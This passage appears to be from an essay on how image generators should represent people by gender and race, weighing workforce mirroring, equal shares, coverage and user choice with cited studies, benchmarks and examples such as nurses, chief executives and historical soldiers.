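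Across 36 prompts and four generators, the images shifted toward the declared target. This check is weaker for targets based on job statistics, because those statistics count race while Nizam and Davis measured skin tone, and the two do not correspond one to one. They also decline to say which target is correct. Their system improves on hidden prompt rewriting by making the choice of target visible, but the user still has to make that choice.

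The same difficulty arises with traits. Chasalow and Levy retell a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to found a congress representing everyone on Earth. One member might stand for cattlemen, for Uruguayans or for men with red beards, and the only perfect congress turns out to be the whole world. Ten traits with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so no set of four pictures could balance them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that researchers who wanted to balance the people in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, could do so for only one trait at a time, because combinations such as race with gender left too few pictures.

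### When the user wants one picture

A picture of one nurse cannot show that 87 percent of nurses are women. Jerzy Neyman addressed a similar problem in statistics in 1934 by calling the sampling method representative, rather than any one sample. On that view, a generator that draws a man for 12.7 percent of requests for a nurse reflects the workforce, even when a particular user gets a woman. However, users can't verify this from their own picture, and may reasonably feel that a fair method did nothing for them.

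A generator trained to make the best guess each time will drift away from mirroring. This would happen, for example, if it scored a point whenever the nurse it drew had the same sex as a nurse chosen at random from the American workforce.

drawing women and men in proportion: 0.873² + 0.127² = 78 percent correct

always drawing a woman: 87 percent correct

The best guesser never draws a man, so it shows the typical nurse to everyone and nobody ever sees the miniature.

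Rounding can have the same effect. Nizam and Davis's method multiplies each group's target share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. The target share for male nurses is 0.127, so for four nurses, 0.127 × 4 = 0.51, which rounds up to one man. For one nurse, 0.127 rounds down to none. Nizam and Davis designed the method for sets, but a product that applied it to single requests would always return a female nurse and a male chief executive, even though it aimed to match the workforce. Drawing at random from the target shares would avoid this.

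*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* suggests two other approaches. One is to keep the picture as vague as the prompt, with stick figures, blurred details or people facing away. Stock silhouettes do this, though viewers still find clues to the figure's sex in them. The other is to return a varied set of pictures, which works only if the user is willing to look at several.

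### Is mirroring neutral?

The case for mirroring as the neutral choice has two premises:

1. A generator should not take sides on how society ought to look.
2. Copying the actual make-up of a job takes no side.

Most critics attack the second. Besides the choice of population, they point to the consequences of treating figures about the past as a guide to what should come next. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans soon after slavery, and argued that the difference was permanent. Activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states, arguing that death rates could change and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the rates.

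Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply similar reasoning to pictures. They cite an early study of image search in which searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results were more or less accurate, but they arguably reinforced an association that keeps women in lower-status work. Engelmann and Susser would replace accuracy with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", which a society meets when it lets its members deal with one another as equals. By this standard, a picture's accuracy doesn't determine whether it harms anyone's standing.

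Defenders of mirroring can reply that no other target is neutral either, and that anyone can check theirs against a published figure. Fraser's standard has no such figure. Engelmann and Susser say the public has to argue the matter out, which doesn't help a developer who must set a default before the argument ends. Being checkable is a good reason to use mirroring when a picture is supposed to inform, but defenders who make this reply give up the claim that mirroring is neutral.

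Generators have not usually matched real-world proportions. In Naik and Nushi's 2023 audit, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce figures, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*.

### Should pictures show what is desirable?

Those who want generators to improve on reality argue that pictures of jobs influence people's ideas of who can do them, and that narrow ideas do harm, for example by putting boys off nursing. They add that developers have to choose some mix of people anyway and should therefore choose one that widens those ideas.

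The evidence for the first step is thin. The image-search experiments by Kay and colleagues and by Guilbeault and colleagues found small effects and did not follow people for long. A small effect on each viewer could still matter if millions of people see the pictures, but the size of the combined effect is a guess.

Showing the world as already fair also carries a risk. If half of all generated chief executives were women, a viewer might conclude that women had no trouble reaching that position. Engelmann and Susser are open to deliberately inaccurate pictures, but they ask when an improved picture becomes a counterproductive distortion, and they accept that inaccurate pictures may make a generator less reliable and less trusted.

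This argument is a better case for coverage than for equal shares. A boy who wonders whether men can be nurses needs to see some male nurses, but he doesn't need to think that half of all nurses are men.

### Does invented diversity misinform?

Some people treat realistic pictures as evidence, like the man in Kennedy and colleagues' study who thought a staged photograph of a calculator proved that prices were rising. If a generator adds people who were not there, as Gemini did in its pictures of Nazi soldiers, those viewers may form false beliefs. So a generator should add variety only where it is consistent with the facts.

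Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, use the musical *Hamilton* to argue that a historically inaccurate cast is not always a problem. It cast people of colour as America's Founding Fathers and won wide acclaim. But a theatre audience knows that the casting is deliberate, whereas a generated picture of a soldier can spread online without its prompt or any sign that someone chose who would appear in it.

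A stronger objection is that the argument proves too much, since every generated person is invented. A picture for "a nurse" doesn't depict any particular hospital, so showing a man is not an error. But "a German soldier in 1943" refers to a particular army at a particular time, and a picture can get that wrong. Two benchmarks use this kind of distinction. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) measures too much diversity and too little as separate errors, and *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests models on one set of questions that call for accuracy and another that calls for diversity.

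Some prompts fall between the two. "A German soldier" with no date could mean someone serving today, who might well be Black. Whether a picture misleads can also depend on how it is used. A picture of four chief executives, two of them women, would suit an article about leadership but mislead in one about how few women run large companies. A generator receives only the prompt, so the writer or editor has to catch the mismatch.

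### Does inclusion help the people it includes?

Many arguments for coverage rest on the assumption that appearing in pictures benefits a group. On this view, a group that never appears is easy to ignore, and including its members more often helps them by making them visible.

Taylor and colleagues warn that including more people in a harmful system's training data can do more harm than good. LAION's aesthetic predictor favoured pictures whose captions mentioned women, which on a simple count is good for women's representation. But people use generators to make sexual images of women without their consent, and in January 2026 thousands of men were doing this on the social network X with its chatbot, Grok. Independent artists also appeared often in the highest-scoring data without having agreed to it, and generators have since taken some of their work.

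Chasalow and Levy add that collecting more data about a neglected group can mean more surveillance, especially of people who are in no position to refuse. They cite a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us".

Exclusion also does harm. A generator trained on few images of nurses in hijabs will draw them badly, which is a loss to a Muslim nurse who wants a picture for a hospital leaflet. Abuse depends on safeguards as well as data, and a company can refuse to make sexual images of real people. Still, the warning shows that inclusion doesn't always help. That depends on whether people agreed to it and on what the system lets others do with their likeness.

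What counts as representative also depends on the prompt. A group probably benefits from appearing more often among generated doctors, but not from appearing more often among generated criminals. A rule requiring equal shares for every prompt would treat both increases as equally good.

### Leaving it to the user

Shaw and colleagues tested whether users would rather choose the variety themselves. They asked 29 university students to make a collage of ten pictures of a subject such as "a Syrian refugee" or the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Everyone started with a plain generator, then tried three others in varying order. One silently rewrote prompts to add diversity, using an instruction reportedly leaked from DALL-E. Another suggested more detailed prompts. The third offered contrasting interpretations drawn from Wikipedia, each with a reason, and made pictures only after the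 user accepted one.

Participants felt less in control with the silent rewriter than with the plain generator. Of those who ranked the systems, 86 percent put the system with contrasting interpretations above the rewriter for control, and 81 percent for appropriateness. Participants gave diversity as a reason for 48 percent of the pictures they added with that system, but only 28 percent of those they added with the rewriter. One participant said racially mixed pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period".

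Factual accuracy alone did not satisfy participants either. One, who was making a collage of "an Arab person", was offered a picture of a Sudanese Arab and recognised that the collage lacked one, but rejected the picture because it felt unfamiliar. Another found the realistic pictures of a Syrian refugee too narrow. Letting people choose the pictures therefore does not guarantee that the selection will cover the range of people in a group.

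The participants also had an hour and a task that rewarded thought. Someone with two minutes to find a picture of a nurse for a slide may not want to read about disputes in the history of nursing. Offering varied pictures takes less effort, and it can prompt people to ask for more variety. In *POET* (2025), which tested a tool that expands prompts automatically, a man designing pictures of coffee-machine customers was pleased to see different ages and immediately wanted different places and uses too.

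### What clients buy and what viewers see

Stock libraries handle representation by stocking the diversity that clients will buy. A library can hold thousands of pictures of nurses, so it doesn't have to settle on one depiction. It can add filters for ethnicity so that buyers can choose, and commission more of whatever sells. How prominent each group becomes therefore depends on sales.

Letting buyers choose how a job is depicted works for those who know what they want, but others get what is popular. Kay and colleagues found that people tend to pick the familiar depiction of a job. If a developer tunes a generator on such choices, the generator will learn that depiction.

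Research suggests that viewers don't always need to see someone like themselves to connect with a picture. Kennedy and colleagues found that generic pictures often touched on people's identities, sometimes because of resemblance. A disabled woman in her sixties or older admired a Paralympian in a stock photograph because she was disabled herself. But a gay man responded strongly to a stock picture that showed a police car and no people. It illustrated a story about a shooting at an LGBTQ+ club and brought back abuse he had suffered. That picture worked better for him than one that showed a gay man as a victim. He had stopped liking another publication after it showed the injured victim of a homophobic attack.

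Viewers also notice when a picture comes from the wrong place. A young woman in the same study objected to a story about Yorkshire illustrated with a woman in front of a red London bus. People in Lagos would presumably also object to a picture of a "family in Lagos" in a suburban American kitchen, even if every face passed a classifier's check. The study had few participants, who discussed news pictures rather than generated ones, so it shows possible reactions but not how common each one is.

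### Where one aim has to give way

A generator can avoid stereotyped staging whatever the target for who appears. It can show nurses treating patients whether 50 or 87 percent of the nurses are women, and doing so would improve the pictures under any of the other aims.

Mirroring and coverage are compatible when the smaller group is not very small and the user sees many pictures. A set of four nurses with three women and one man would satisfy coverage while staying much closer to the workforce than two of each. For historical prompts, mirroring should come first, because any fixed minimum can misrepresent who was there.

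Images of nurses or chief executives cannot both mirror the workforce and show men and women in equal shares. Coverage, which means including each group without fixing its share, is the more defensible default for ordinary present-day jobs, since it shows that men can be nurses without suggesting that half of nurses are men. An editor who needs an accurate picture of the workforce should be able to ask for that instead.

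Developers still need a default even if users can decide who appears in a picture, because many people will type two words and take the first result. For those users, developers have to choose how often "a nurse" produces a picture of a man. Publishing that rate and the population it is based on would at least let people dispute the choice.
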